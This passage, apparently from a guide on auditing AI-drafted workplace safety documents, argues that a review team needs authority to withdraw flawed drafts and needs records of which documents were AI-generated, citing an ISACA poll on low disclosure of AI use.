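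Finally, the team needs the authority to act on what it finds in the sample. If one of the four low-risk drafts leaves out a hazard because of a flaw in the template, the other 20 and last month's drafts probably have the same gap. Someone has to be able to withdraw them all, which requires a record of which documents came from AI. Such records may be rare. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), a poll of more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security and related work, found little disclosure of AI use in their organisations. Without a record, the team would have to search every safety document on the site for the same omission, which would use up its 20 hours a week before it could check any new drafts.
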